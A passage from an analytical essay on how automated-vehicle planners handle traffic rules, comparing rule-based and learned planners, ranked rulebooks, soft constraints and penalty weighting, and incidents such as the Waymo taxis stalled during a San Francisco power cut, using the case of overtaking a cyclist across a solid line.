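| Standard, 2026 | Reactive, rule-based | 92.1 | 87.1 (ExecDiffuser) |
| Hard, 2026 | Recorded | 65.1 | 79.1 (ExecDiffuser) |
| Hard, 2026 | Reactive, rule-based | 75.2 | 74.6 (ExecDiffuser) |
| Hard, 2025 | Reactive, learned | 67.3 | 75.7 (Diffusion Planner) |

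Pei and colleagues took PDM-Closed's scores from earlier papers rather than running it again, so small differences in the 2026 rows mean little. The learned planner's 14-point lead on hard scenes with recorded traffic is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The reactive traffic may also have inflated the rule-based planners' scores. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the simulated drivers also use a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with vehicles controlled by a model trained on real traffic. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed lost eight points and the learned Diffusion Planner gained seven, which reversed their order. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5. Rules therefore remain competitive in ordinary traffic, but part of their advantage in difficult traffic came from the simulator.

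These scores are weaker evidence about rule-based execution than the labels suggest. PDM-Closed is called "rule-based" because people wrote it by hand, but it selects a trajectory by combining scores for rule compliance, progress and comfort, which is a simple kind of weighing. The plain Intelligent Driver Model is a purer example of rule-based execution, and it scores much lower. The strongest system that Le Large and colleagues tested combines both approaches with a fixed safety check, scoring 95.6 with recorded traffic and 94.2 with reactive traffic.

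The benchmark is also unsuitable for judging the cyclist case. A vehicle that crossed the line would drive against the direction of traffic for several seconds, which could reduce its score to zero however good its reasons were.

### How fixed rules fail

Two rules can conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a vehicle that encounters an obstacle too late to stop and must either hit it or swerve across a double line. Engineers can add an exception that permits crossing the line to avoid a collision, but this would allow the vehicle to swerve into an oncoming car, so they need a further exception for oncoming traffic. They also have to check each new rule against all the old ones, and the number of pairs rises from 190 with 20 rules to 19,900 with 200. Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "potentially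 destructive" because it can overturn choices that the existing rules had settled, and they propose ranking the rules by priority.

Sometimes no rule covers the case. Le Large and colleagues ran ten scenes with crashed cars in the way, and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored zero in all of them. Its trajectories stay within a metre of the lane centre, which is probably not enough to get around a wreck. The largely learned planner also scored zero, so this weakness isn't limited to rule-based planners.

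An engineer could write a special rule for wrecks, and in simulation such rules work well. On CARLA, another driving simulator, the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73, compared with 64 for the learned planner in *CaRL*. But PDM-Lite receives the scenario type in advance and has specialised rules for some types. On a real road, someone would have to anticipate each situation, and the vehicle would have to recognise it when it occurred.

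A rule can also apply where it doesn't serve its purpose. Obeying a no-passing line, for example, does little good when the opposite lane is visibly empty for a long way. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) bases its version of the cyclist case on a real drive, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road, while a human driver overtook illegally.

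The British exception for cyclists below 10 miles an hour is one way to repair such a rule, but it uses the cyclist's speed as a stand-in for whether passing serves the rule's purpose. A cyclist doing 11 miles an hour on a clear, straight road falls outside the exception, although the reasons for passing are almost the same. Legislators or engineers could add conditions for visibility, oncoming traffic and the length of the queue. Each condition would make the rule fit its purpose better, but would also make it longer and harder to predict and verify, which would weaken the case for a fixed rule.

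Vague terms cause a different problem. A human driver can follow an instruction to overtake only "when safe", but a programmer has to replace it with numbers. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 14 metres per second and the cyclist at seven, and the vehicle has to gain 28 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and return. That takes four seconds, in which the vehicle travels 56 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed would cover another 56, so the programmer might require 112 metres of clear road plus a margin. If the oncoming driver is speeding at 20 metres per second, the distance needed rises to 136 metres, before any margin.

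The programmer could use the larger figure everywhere, but the vehicle would miss many safe manoeuvres. Adding rules for different roads and weather would help, but someone would have to choose those numbers too. Safety envelopes have the same problem. If a vehicle on a wet road can reliably brake at only three metres per second squared instead of four, the 31-metre distance in the earlier example becomes 41. Somebody still has to judge in advance what is safe on roads they may never have seen.

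Finally, sometimes every available plan breaks a constraint. For example, a truck might break down in front of an automated vehicle that has already entered a junction. The vehicle is not allowed to cross the double line to get around the truck or to stop in the junction. Engineers need a fallback rule for such cases, and the usual one is to stop anyway. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop when they are unsure.

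Stopping is often the right fallback. In the system that Le Large and colleagues built, the vehicle brakes hard if neither planner offers a trajectory that passes the check. It did so in only 197 of 166,806 time steps, and in one scene the braking prevented a collision with a vehicle turning across the road. But a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Designers can also have the vehicle ask a person at a remote centre for help, though this only works if somebody answers.

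### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, the taxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. People had to remove about 60 of them from the streets by hand, and one taxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

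Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's vehicles had a rule for dark traffic lights, which was to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then take turns. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. However, a vehicle sometimes sends a request for staff to confirm its choice before it proceeds. So many vehicles sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

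If this account is right, the vehicles recognised the dark lights, and a rule covered the situation. The trouble came from waiting for confirmation, a precaution that Waymo had introduced when it was running fewer cars. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time it made traffic worse. Waymo responded much as a defender of fixed rules would recommend, by giving the vehicles information about regional outages so that they would proceed more decisively. This should help in the next power cut but is less reassuring about other emergencies. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that the vehicles can cope with an earthquake.

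Some incidents with stranded robotaxis don't involve a rigid rule. An investigator can separate a planning fault from a perception fault by giving the planner a correct description of the scene and checking whether it still makes the wrong choice. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, mentions a Waymo vehicle that failed to detect a stowaway in its trunk, which was a sensing failure. It also mentions vehicles that failed to stop for school buses. Without their records, an outsider cannot tell whether these vehicles misread the buses or recognised them and chose badly.

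The same uncertainty applies to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some ran out of power, and one drove over a lit firework. Congestion and empty batteries could explain most of this, even if no rigid rule was involved.

### Do deployed vehicles run on rigid rules?

Suryana and colleagues write that current planning systems "typically rely on rigid rules". Some experts in the interview study assumed much the same.

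Leading companies now describe systems built around learned models. When Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, it said a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. In late 2025, Waymo described a large learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that checks them. Wayve, a British developer, also trains neural networks to drive directly from sensor data. These are the companies' own descriptions, which outsiders have little opportunity to check.

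Reports from the road also fit poorly with the premise that automated vehicles execute fixed rules. Police in Austin told investigators that Waymo vehicles had crossed double solid lines and driven into areas officers had closed, according to GSMinfo. A planner with a hard constraint against crossing such lines would not have crossed one it had correctly detected. But a perception fault could also explain these cases, so they are only weak evidence about the planner.

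Some learned planners still use fixed rules, however. Pei and colleagues' planner discards any trajectory that leaves the drivable area or leads to an imminent collision, and if no trajectory remains, it carries out a fixed emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's description suggests that its system combines learned planning and fixed rules in a similar way.

This makes it harder to explain why a particular vehicle stays behind a cyclist. A hard constraint may have ruled out crossing, or the network may have learned to stay back because most drivers in its training data did. Learning does not guarantee that the network responds to the right reason either, since it may have picked up on the paint, as the image classifier did on snow. An engineer can amend a constraint and verify the change, but the network has no such line of code to edit, so the engineer would have to change the training and then test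 whether the vehicle now crosses only where it should.

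## Can ranking the rules resolve their conflicts?

If every rule is a hard constraint, a planner has no acceptable option when each available plan breaks a rule. Ranking the rules avoids this by letting the planner break a less important rule to keep a more important one. Censi and colleagues developed this idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, and they call a ranked set of rules a rulebook.

### How a rulebook compares outcomes

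An outcome here includes the movements of the vehicle and everyone else in the scene. A rule is a function *r* that assigns each outcome *x* a number, *r*(*x*), which is zero if the outcome complies and larger the worse the violation. A rule can represent a traffic law, a safety margin, the passenger's comfort or the length of the route.

The choice of function matters most when the vehicle has to break the rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 kilometres an hour and the function is 1 if the vehicle ever exceeds it and 0 otherwise. If the vehicle has to speed for a moment, the function is 1, and it stays 1 if the vehicle speeds for a minute. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit instead, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For a solid line, an engineer could count the seconds that any wheel spends across it.

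Engineers then rank the rules, but they don't have to rank every pair. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, while the safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable. Two rules can also have equal rank. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives clearance on the left and clearance on the right as an example.

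Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. In symbols:

*x* ≲ *y* if, for every *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is some *r*′ > *r* with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

If this holds in only one direction, one outcome is strictly better. If it holds in neither, the two outcomes are incomparable under the rulebook. When engineers rank all the rules in a single line, they get a lexicographic order, in which the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

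A ranking can replace some written exceptions, such as the one that permits crossing a double line to avoid an obstacle. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying within the line, the vehicle will cross without needing an exception. If a car is coming the other way, however, swerving also causes a collision. Censi and colleagues deal with this by splitting the collision rule in two and ranking the avoidance of collisions for which the vehicle is at fault above the avoidance of those that someone else causes.

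Researchers tested such a ranking on the planner of a research car. They gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 9.5²/(2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, to stop and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted alike, the planner chose to hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave the car more distance to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. The ranking worked as intended, but it made the planner choose a faster impact to avoid being at fault. A strict ranking would lead to the same choice however much faster the impact was.

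### Four ways to deal with an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate partial rankings with a vehicle that finds an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible trajectories and four rules.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stop at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: pass within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer than *a* |
| *c*: cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer than *b* |
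| *d*: cross it by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between but not ranked against each other. Trajectory *b* is better than *a* because it does better on blockage and worse only on path length. Trajectory *c* is better than *d*, which differs only in being longer. Both *c* and *d* are better than *a*.

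But *b* and *c* are incomparable. Trajectory *b* does worse on clearance, and *c* does worse on lane keeping. Blockage is the only rule ranked above either of these, and the two trajectories tie on it. The planner can reject *a* and *d* but has no basis for choosing between *b* and *c*.

An engineer has to rank lane keeping against clearance to settle the choice. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and if clearance ranks higher, it is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. Censi and colleagues got the same result when they planned a path around a stationary vehicle. Their planner stayed in the lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked first, but crossed the boundary to leave enough room when clearance did.

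Trajectories *a*, *b* and *c* resemble the three options in the cyclist case: staying behind, squeezing past and crossing the line. But *a* loses under both rankings, because blockage is at the top of each and a stationary obstacle blocks the vehicle completely. A vehicle behind a cyclist keeps moving at half its normal speed, so someone has to decide whether that counts as blockage and, if so, how important it is.

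### Adding to a rulebook

Censi and colleagues expect regulators or engineers to start with a partial ranking and fill it in. For example, a base rulebook might contain what many countries have in common, and local versions would add the rest. They define three operations for doing this:

- Priority refinement adds a priority between two rules, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
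- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding them together with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each operation provably preserves every strict preference in the original rulebook. If passing the obstacle ranked above stopping, it will still do so after any number of these operations. A developer in one city can therefore add local detail without overturning a national regulator's choice.

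The theorem preserves bad choices as well as good ones, and it does not cover a new rule that belongs near the top of the ranking. Suppose engineers forgot to include a rule about giving way to ambulances. Augmentation would put it below passenger comfort, where it would do little good. Ranking it higher could reverse earlier preferences, so the engineers would have to check those again.

Still, a large set of rules is easier to organise with a ranking than with a list of exceptions. nuTonomy's own software had about 15 rules when the paper appeared. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They consider every priority open to discussion except human safety, which comes first. With safety fixed at the top, the other 11 groups can be ordered in almost 40 million ways.

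### Relaxing rules in a controller

A rulebook can compare trajectories, but a vehicle also needs a way to find a good one that its steering and brakes can follow. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) developed a controller that gives up the lowest-priority rules first. They sort the rules into classes and rank every class against the others, so any two rules can be compared.

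The controller begins by looking for a trajectory that obeys every rule. It turns each rule into an inequality that limits the steering and acceleration commands, so that a vehicle that complies now will go on complying. If no commands satisfy all the inequalities, it relaxes some of the rules and tries again. With three classes, from O₁ at the bottom to O₃ at the top, it relaxes them in this order:

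nothing; O₁; O₂; O₁ and O₂; O₃; O₁ and O₃; O₂ and O₃; all three

The search stops at the first set that works. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra class, from 8 with three classes to 4,096 with 12.

When the controller relaxes a rule, it lets the vehicle miss the inequality by some amount δ but adds *p*δ² to the quantity it minimises, so the rule still affects the plan. The penalty *p* is larger for rules in higher classes. The controller never relaxes the vehicle's physical limits, such as its maximum braking.

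Xiao and colleagues tested the controller in three simulated scenes with eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranked highest and the minimum speed lowest. In the first two scenes, the vehicle got past pedestrians, parked cars and a moving car by breaking only the minimum speed rule. The scores for breaking that rule were 0.54 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The third scene resembles the cyclist case. A pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle that stood in the way. The controller again broke only the minimum speed rule, this time by stopping behind the parked vehicle. Under the ranking, no better trajectory existed. Xiao and colleagues remarked that this might not be desirable, so they relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort as well. The vehicle then left its lane slightly and drove past, scoring 0.06 for lane keeping and 0.36 for minimum speed.

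They also use the ranking to judge trajectories after the fact, and a trajectory fails if the controller can find a better one. In the first scene, a hand-drawn trajectory with a minimum speed violation of 0.68 failed because the controller had found one with 0.54. By this standard, the trajectory they preferred in the third scene should fail too, because it breaks the lane-keeping rule when stopping would break only a lower-ranked one. The researchers evidently gave getting past the parked vehicle a higher priority than it had in their ranking.

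### Ranking by very unequal penalties

Solving the problem again for each set of relaxed rules takes time, and a vehicle may have to replan ten times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that solves a single problem at each step instead. The controller sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers and multiplies the square of the violation in each tier by a penalty: 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for regulation, 10² for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

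The safety penalty is 1,000 times the regulatory penalty, which is 1,000 times the comfort penalty, which is 100 times the efficiency penalty. Because the controller squares the violations, a breach of a traffic rule counts as much as a comfort violation about 32 (√1,000) times as large, leaving aside differences in units. A large enough gain in comfort can therefore outweigh a small breach of a traffic rule. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the method as a bias towards the higher tiers rather than a lexicographic order.

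They tested the controller in simulation on 150 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. It achieved 93.6% compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and 91.5% for their version of PDM-Closed. To test the effect of the tiers, they gave all four tiers the same penalty. The average shortfall relative to the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. It was 1.03 points when every tier had the heavy safety penalty, so making all the rules stricter did not substitute for ordering them. These effects are small, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.04-point shortfall runs from a 1.07-point shortfall to a 0.52-point advantage.

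At every step, the controller records how far it violates each rule, so an engineer can later see which rules it relaxed. It relaxed its route rule on about 17% of steps but the speed limit on 1.6%, even though both are in the regulatory tier. How often the controller relaxes a rule therefore depends on more than the rule's tier.

The tests provide little evidence about crossing a solid line. The controller has no separate term for intruding into another lane, and it takes its route from the path the human driver followed. Behind a cyclist, whether it overtook would depend partly on whether the human driver had.

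Other researchers keep the partial ranking, which can leave some rules incomparable. In *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026), each outcome is a path through a graph of possible states. The search can end with several paths, none better than the others, and the planner then needs another way to choose.

### A strict ranking in the cyclist case

Suppose, as before, that the vehicle normally travels at 14 metres per second and the cyclist at seven. Crossing the line to overtake takes about four seconds. Each second spent behind the cyclist delays the vehicle by half a second, so a trip that normally takes 20 minutes would take 40 if the vehicle followed the cyclist all the way, a delay of 1,200 seconds. If the cyclist takes up 0.6 metres of the lane, passing within the lane leaves a gap of 0.6 metres, 0.9 short of the required 1.5.

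| Manoeuvre | Clearance shortfall | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 s | 1,200 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |

If the cyclist's clearance ranks highest, the planner rejects squeezing past. If not crossing the line ranks next, the planner stays behind the cyclist, because zero seconds across the line is better than four. It never compares delays, so it would make the same choice if the delay were ten hours.

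If avoiding delay ranks above obeying the solid line, the opposite problem arises. Suppose the solid line changes to a broken one 14 metres ahead. By waiting two seconds, the vehicle could overtake legally and lose only one second. The planner would still cross the solid line immediately to save that second.

Most people would presumably want the vehicle to wait if the delay is short and consider crossing the line if it is very long, but neither order produces this. Leaving the delay rule and the line rule incomparable doesn't help either, since staying behind and crossing would then also be incomparable.

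### Setting a limit on delay

An engineer can repair the ranking with a rule that counts only the delay beyond some limit *L*:

excess delay = max(0, delay − *L*)

The engineer then ranks clearance first, excess delay second, staying off the solid line third and ordinary delay last. If only delay beyond 120 seconds counts as excess, the vehicle waits for the broken line 14 metres ahead, because neither waiting nor crossing now causes excess delay, and staying off the solid line ranks above avoiding ordinary delay. If the vehicle would otherwise be stuck for the whole trip, staying behind would cause 1,080 seconds of excess delay, so it crosses the solid line.

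*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a general version of this repair. Each rule has a threshold, and the planner compares plans only by how far their risk of violating the rule exceeds that threshold. All plans at or below the threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, so the planner compares them on the next rule.

Safety rules need thresholds at least as much as delay rules do. Two manoeuvres almost never carry exactly the same estimated collision risk. If collision risk ranks highest without a threshold, the vehicle always chooses the manoeuvre with the lower estimate, however small the difference, and the rules below hardly ever matter. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Crossing on a clear, straight road might carry a risk of one in five million, which is acceptable, while crossing before a blind bend might carry a risk of one in 10,000,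 which is not. The guidelines from the interview study had no such threshold.

The engineer also has to decide how to turn uncertain harm into a single number. Wongpiromsarn allows a different measure for each rule, including the average harm and the average over the worst cases. Suppose crossing has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and otherwise causes none, while staying behind always causes two. Crossing then causes one unit on average, but 100 units on average over the worst 1% of cases. Staying behind causes two by either measure. A threshold of 1.5 on the average would permit crossing and rule out staying behind, while a threshold of ten on the worst-case measure would permit staying behind and rule out crossing.

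Delay is harder to measure than it appears from the formula. Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller plans three seconds ahead, and in that time behind the cyclist the vehicle loses only 1.5 seconds. A planner with the same horizon would never predict a delay of 120 seconds, so it would have to keep a running count of the time already lost. It would then follow the cyclist for four minutes, or almost 1.7 kilometres, before it crossed. If a second cyclist appeared soon after, the count would already be at its limit and the vehicle would cross at once. If the count instead restarted with each cyclist, the vehicle might wait four minutes behind every one.

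It also matters whose delay is counted. Under the stricter guidelines from the interview study, the passenger's convenience never justifies crossing, but a collective problem might. An engineer could rank the passenger's delay below the line and the combined excess delay of the drivers behind above it. With ten cars in the queue, the drivers lose a total of five seconds for every second behind the cyclist, so their combined delay reaches 120 seconds after 24 seconds. If nobody is behind, the vehicle never crosses.

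### Imitating a trade-off

With a single limit, the original problem still occurs, but in a different place. A delay below 120 seconds never justifies even a brief crossing, but above 120, saving one more second justifies a crossing of any length that is safe enough. The vehicle would spend 40 seconds in the opposite lane instead of four if that avoided the last second of excess delay.

More thresholds make the ranking less abrupt. Suppose an engineer thinks that each second across the line is worth 30 seconds of delay. The following ranking roughly reproduces this exchange rate:

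1. Clearance from the cyclist
2. Time across the line beyond 8 seconds
3. Delay beyond 240 seconds
4. Time across the line beyond 4 seconds
5. Delay beyond 120 seconds
6. Any time across the line
7. Any delay

The table compares the ranking with the exchange rate in five cases where crossing is safe enough and avoids all the delay.

| Delay if the vehicle stays behind | Time across the line if it crosses | Choice at 30 to 1 | Choice under the ranking |
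|---|---|---|---|
| 130 s | 3 s | Cross | Cross |
| 130 s | 6 s | Stay behind | Stay behind |
| 250 s | 6 s | Cross | Cross |
| 250 s | 9 s | Stay behind | Stay behind |
| 200 s | 6 s | Cross | Stay behind |

In the last case, the exchange rate makes six seconds across the line equivalent to 180 seconds of delay, so crossing is slightly better. The ranking does not favour crossing because the delay is below 240 seconds and the crossing lasts more than four seconds. Finer steps would reduce such errors, and with enough steps the ranking could match the exchange rate as closely as desired over a limited range of delays.

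So ranked rules can imitate weighing if someone chooses the thresholds well. The engineer who sets the thresholds at 120 and 240 seconds has already weighed delay against crossing the line, and the planner only applies the result. When there are only one or two thresholds, people can understand and argue about a two-minute limit more easily than a numerical weight. But a ranking that needed dozens of thresholds to cover several reasons would be at least as hard to understand as the weights it imitates.

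### When the ranking itself should change

The right order may also depend on the situation, which is why the priorities in *ScenicRules* are only a baseline. An ambulance on duty, for example, may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against the flow of traffic. A planner could store several rankings and switch between them, but it would need another rule for when to switch. When a passenger in an ordinary car urgently needs a hospital, the car will use the right ranking only if someone has included that situation and the car can recognise it.

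Reordering the rules cannot help if one of them measures the wrong thing. Suppose police have closed the opposite lane to traffic but the solid line is still there. A rule that counts the seconds a vehicle spends across the line gives the same result as before, so with the 120-second limit the vehicle may follow the cyclist for four minutes beside a closed lane. An engineer could count only the seconds during which an oncoming vehicle might arrive. The planner would then respond to the danger the line is meant to prevent, but the rule would no longer match the law, which prohibits crossing the line whether or not anyone is coming.

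## How can one planner weigh reasons from different decision levels?

A priority or weight has no effect unless it reaches the part of the planner that chooses the manoeuvre. This is hard to arrange because separate software handles each decision level and runs at a different speed. *Parametrized Maneuvers Governor for Decision Making in Automated Driving* (Di Cairano, Skibik and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design, in which a decision layer chooses manoeuvres and a motion planner below it computes trajectories. The decision layer plans further ahead than the motion planner, updates less often and uses a simpler model of how the vehicle moves.

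Reasons can get lost between these layers. The route software may calculate that following the cyclist will double the length of the trip, but a motion planner that plans only three seconds ahead will predict a delay of only 1.5 seconds. If the motion planner receives only a lane to follow and a target speed from the layers above, it will plan the same trajectory for a passenger with an important meeting as for one out for a drive.

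Information about traffic rules can also be lost between decision levels. Nolte, Ernst and colleagues (2018) point out in *Representing the Unknown* that full information about lane markings, obstacles and the relevant traffic rules exists only at the tactical level. The level below works with simpler geometric features. It might record a boundary 1.5 metres to the vehicle's left, but not whether it is a kerb, a solid line or a broken one.

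### Constraints, shared costs and whole policies

One way to connect the levels is for the upper layer to pass constraints and goals down to the lower one, as in a decision layer that Di Cairano and colleagues built. Each manoeuvre has a goal region, such as the stretch of lane just ahead of the cyclist, which can move at the cyclist's speed. The software works backwards from the goal to find all the states from which the vehicle could reach it in time, and does the same for possible collisions. It then looks for a target speed and road position that would take the vehicle to the goal without a collision. If it finds them, the manoeuvre is feasible and the software passes the goal to the motion planner. The method is fast because it checks only the vehicle's current state and a few target values, instead of every point along many trajectories.

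However, the result is a yes or a no. The decision layer can establish whether the vehicle can overtake before the next bend, but its calculation does not include the strength of the reasons for overtaking.

Strict constraints can also leave the layer below with no option except stopping. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a parked van that hides part of the pavement on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The area a hidden pedestrian could reach within a second extends to within five metres of the vehicle. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 9), or about 5.6 metres, to stop, even with very hard braking. If the upper layer requires guaranteed safety, no trajectory past the van meets that constraint. A vehicle that applied this constraint everywhere would drive slowly and stop often.

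Another way to connect the levels is to share cost terms. The upper layer adds a penalty based on the situation in which the motion planner's short trajectory ends. For example, it could add 60 seconds of expected delay to any trajectory that leaves the vehicle behind the cyclist, because the next legal passing place is 840 metres away. The motion planner can then account for the whole delay while planning only three seconds ahead. But the penalty is only as accurate as the upper layer's estimate, and it becomes outdated if the cyclist turns off.

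A planner can also weigh reasons from different levels together by comparing several complete policies. In multi-policy decision-making, which roboticists at the University of Michigan developed in the 2010s, the planner has a short list of ways to drive, such as "follow the cyclist" or "overtake when the lane is clear". It simulates each policy and the likely responses of other road users, scores the results, and carries out the highest-scoring policy until the next round. PDM-Closed, the planner that did so well on the nuPlan benchmark, similarly simulates and scores 15 trajectories. Because the score covers the whole manoeuvre, it can combine a moral consideration with the length of the trip and the harshness of the braking.

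This takes a lot of computing, because with three policies and 20 possible ways for the other road users to behave, the planner has to run 60 simulations for every decision. Di Cairano and colleagues argue that computing a trajectory for every manoeuvre and comparing the results wastes scarce computing power, and that it is practical only in simple settings, mainly on highways. The planner also can't choose a policy that isn't on its list. In the cyclist case, if "take the next side street" is missing, the planner still has to choose between waiting and passing.

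### Tracking as a sum of reasons

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, tried to express meaningful human control as a quantity that a vehicle could maximise. Their test case is an automated vehicle that has to decide when to overtake a cyclist on a two-way urban street. They include one tactical reason, which is to avoid an accident or a feeling of danger, and one strategic reason, which is the driver's wish for a short trip. Each reason gets a score for how well the vehicle satisfies it, and the tracking condition becomes the sum:

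tracking = *S* + *D*

The safety score, *S*, runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the gaps on either side of the vehicle, between it and the cyclist and between it and the centre line, and falls with speed. The duration score, *D*, falls the longer the vehicle takes to get past. The tracing condition becomes knowledge multiplied by capacity, *K* × *C*, where *K* grows with each cyclist the vehicle meets and *C* falls when overtaking goes badly. The vehicle overtakes when

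2 × *K* × *C* × *S* > *D*

A low *D* means the vehicle is neglecting the driver's wish for a short trip, so waiting makes overtaking more likely. At the first encounter *K* is 0.4 and *C* is 1. If *S* is 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.48, and the vehicle waits until *D* drops below 0.48. After many successful encounters *K* approaches 1 and the left-hand side approaches 1.2. Since *D* should not exceed 1, the vehicle then overtakes at once, even though the gap is the same as when it waited at the first encounter.

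Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and wove from side to side, partly at random, while the vehicle had a desired speed of 12 metres per second. Once the vehicle began to overtake, it carried on regardless. If the cyclist swerved into its path, the model recorded a bad experience, which lowered *C* and slightly increased the target gap for the next encounter. As the encounters went on, bad experiences became rarer and the vehicle got past sooner. It never slowed down while passing, because the optimisation always kept it at its desired speed.

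The model shows that a planner can combine a tactical reason and a strategic one in a single decision, but it leaves out the hard part of the cyclist case. Calvert and Mecacci exclude norms, values and the law because of their complexity. The centre line appears only as something to keep away from, and the safety score falls to zero as the vehicle approaches it, so crossing is never an option. With distances in metres and the published settings, the published safety formula gives zero at every position in the lane, so the simulation must have used a different scale.

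The use of a sum is more troubling. Calvert and Mecacci say their choice of a sum with equal weights is arbitrary, and a sum lets a gain on one side make up for a loss on the other. A vehicle could score higher by satisfying the driver's hurry at the expense of the cyclist's safety, or by improving its tracing score while ignoring more human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had presented tracking and tracing as two necessary conditions. Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity because neither is enough without the other, and the same argument would support multiplying tracking by tracing.

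### Duties as constraints, aims as costs

Engineers who want to include the law in a planner need to decide how to represent it mathematically. In a 2016 chapter, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton compare two traditions in ethics with the two parts of an optimal control problem, in which software searches for the steering, throttle and braking commands that best achieve a set of goals. Consequentialism, which focuses on outcomes, resembles a cost function. Deontology, which holds that some acts are forbidden or required whatever the outcome, resembles a set of constraints.

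A planner could treat traffic law as either a hard constraint or a cost. Gerdes and Thornton argue against making every law a hard constraint, because human drivers seem to treat most laws as costs that can give way somewhat. Thornton, Gerdes and two colleagues applied this idea in a 2017 controller. As Nolte and colleagues summarise it, avoiding collisions was a hard constraint, while traffic rules and other ethical considerations were soft constraints, which the vehicle could break with a penalty.

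For the solid line, a soft constraint has the form

*y* ≤ *L* + ε, with ε ≥ 0

where *y* is the position of the vehicle's left edge, *L* the position of the line and ε the distance by which the vehicle crosses it. As in Xiao and colleagues' controller, the planner adds a penalty for ε to the other costs. With a very high penalty the line acts like a wall, and with a low one the vehicle cuts across it to save a second or two. Engineers can also put a limit on ε itself. A limit of 1.5 metres would let the vehicle pull out far enough to give a cyclist room but not wander across the whole of the opposite lane.

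The division between duties and aims therefore doesn't determine how a planner should treat a particular rule. An engineer can make the rule about solid lines a hard constraint, so that it acts as a duty no delay can outweigh, or a soft constraint, which the planner can trade against other aims even though it remains a constraint in the mathematical formulation.

In her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) applied such methods to a real vehicle. She designed speed controllers for approaching a place where a pedestrian might cross. The vehicle cannot know the pedestrian's intention, so the controller chooses the vehicle's acceleration based on how likely the pedestrian is to cross. Thornton tested the controllers on a closed course, which is better evidence than simulation that the calculations can run in real time. But the controllers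 control only speed, so they do not address whether the vehicle should cross a line.

### Who bears the risk?

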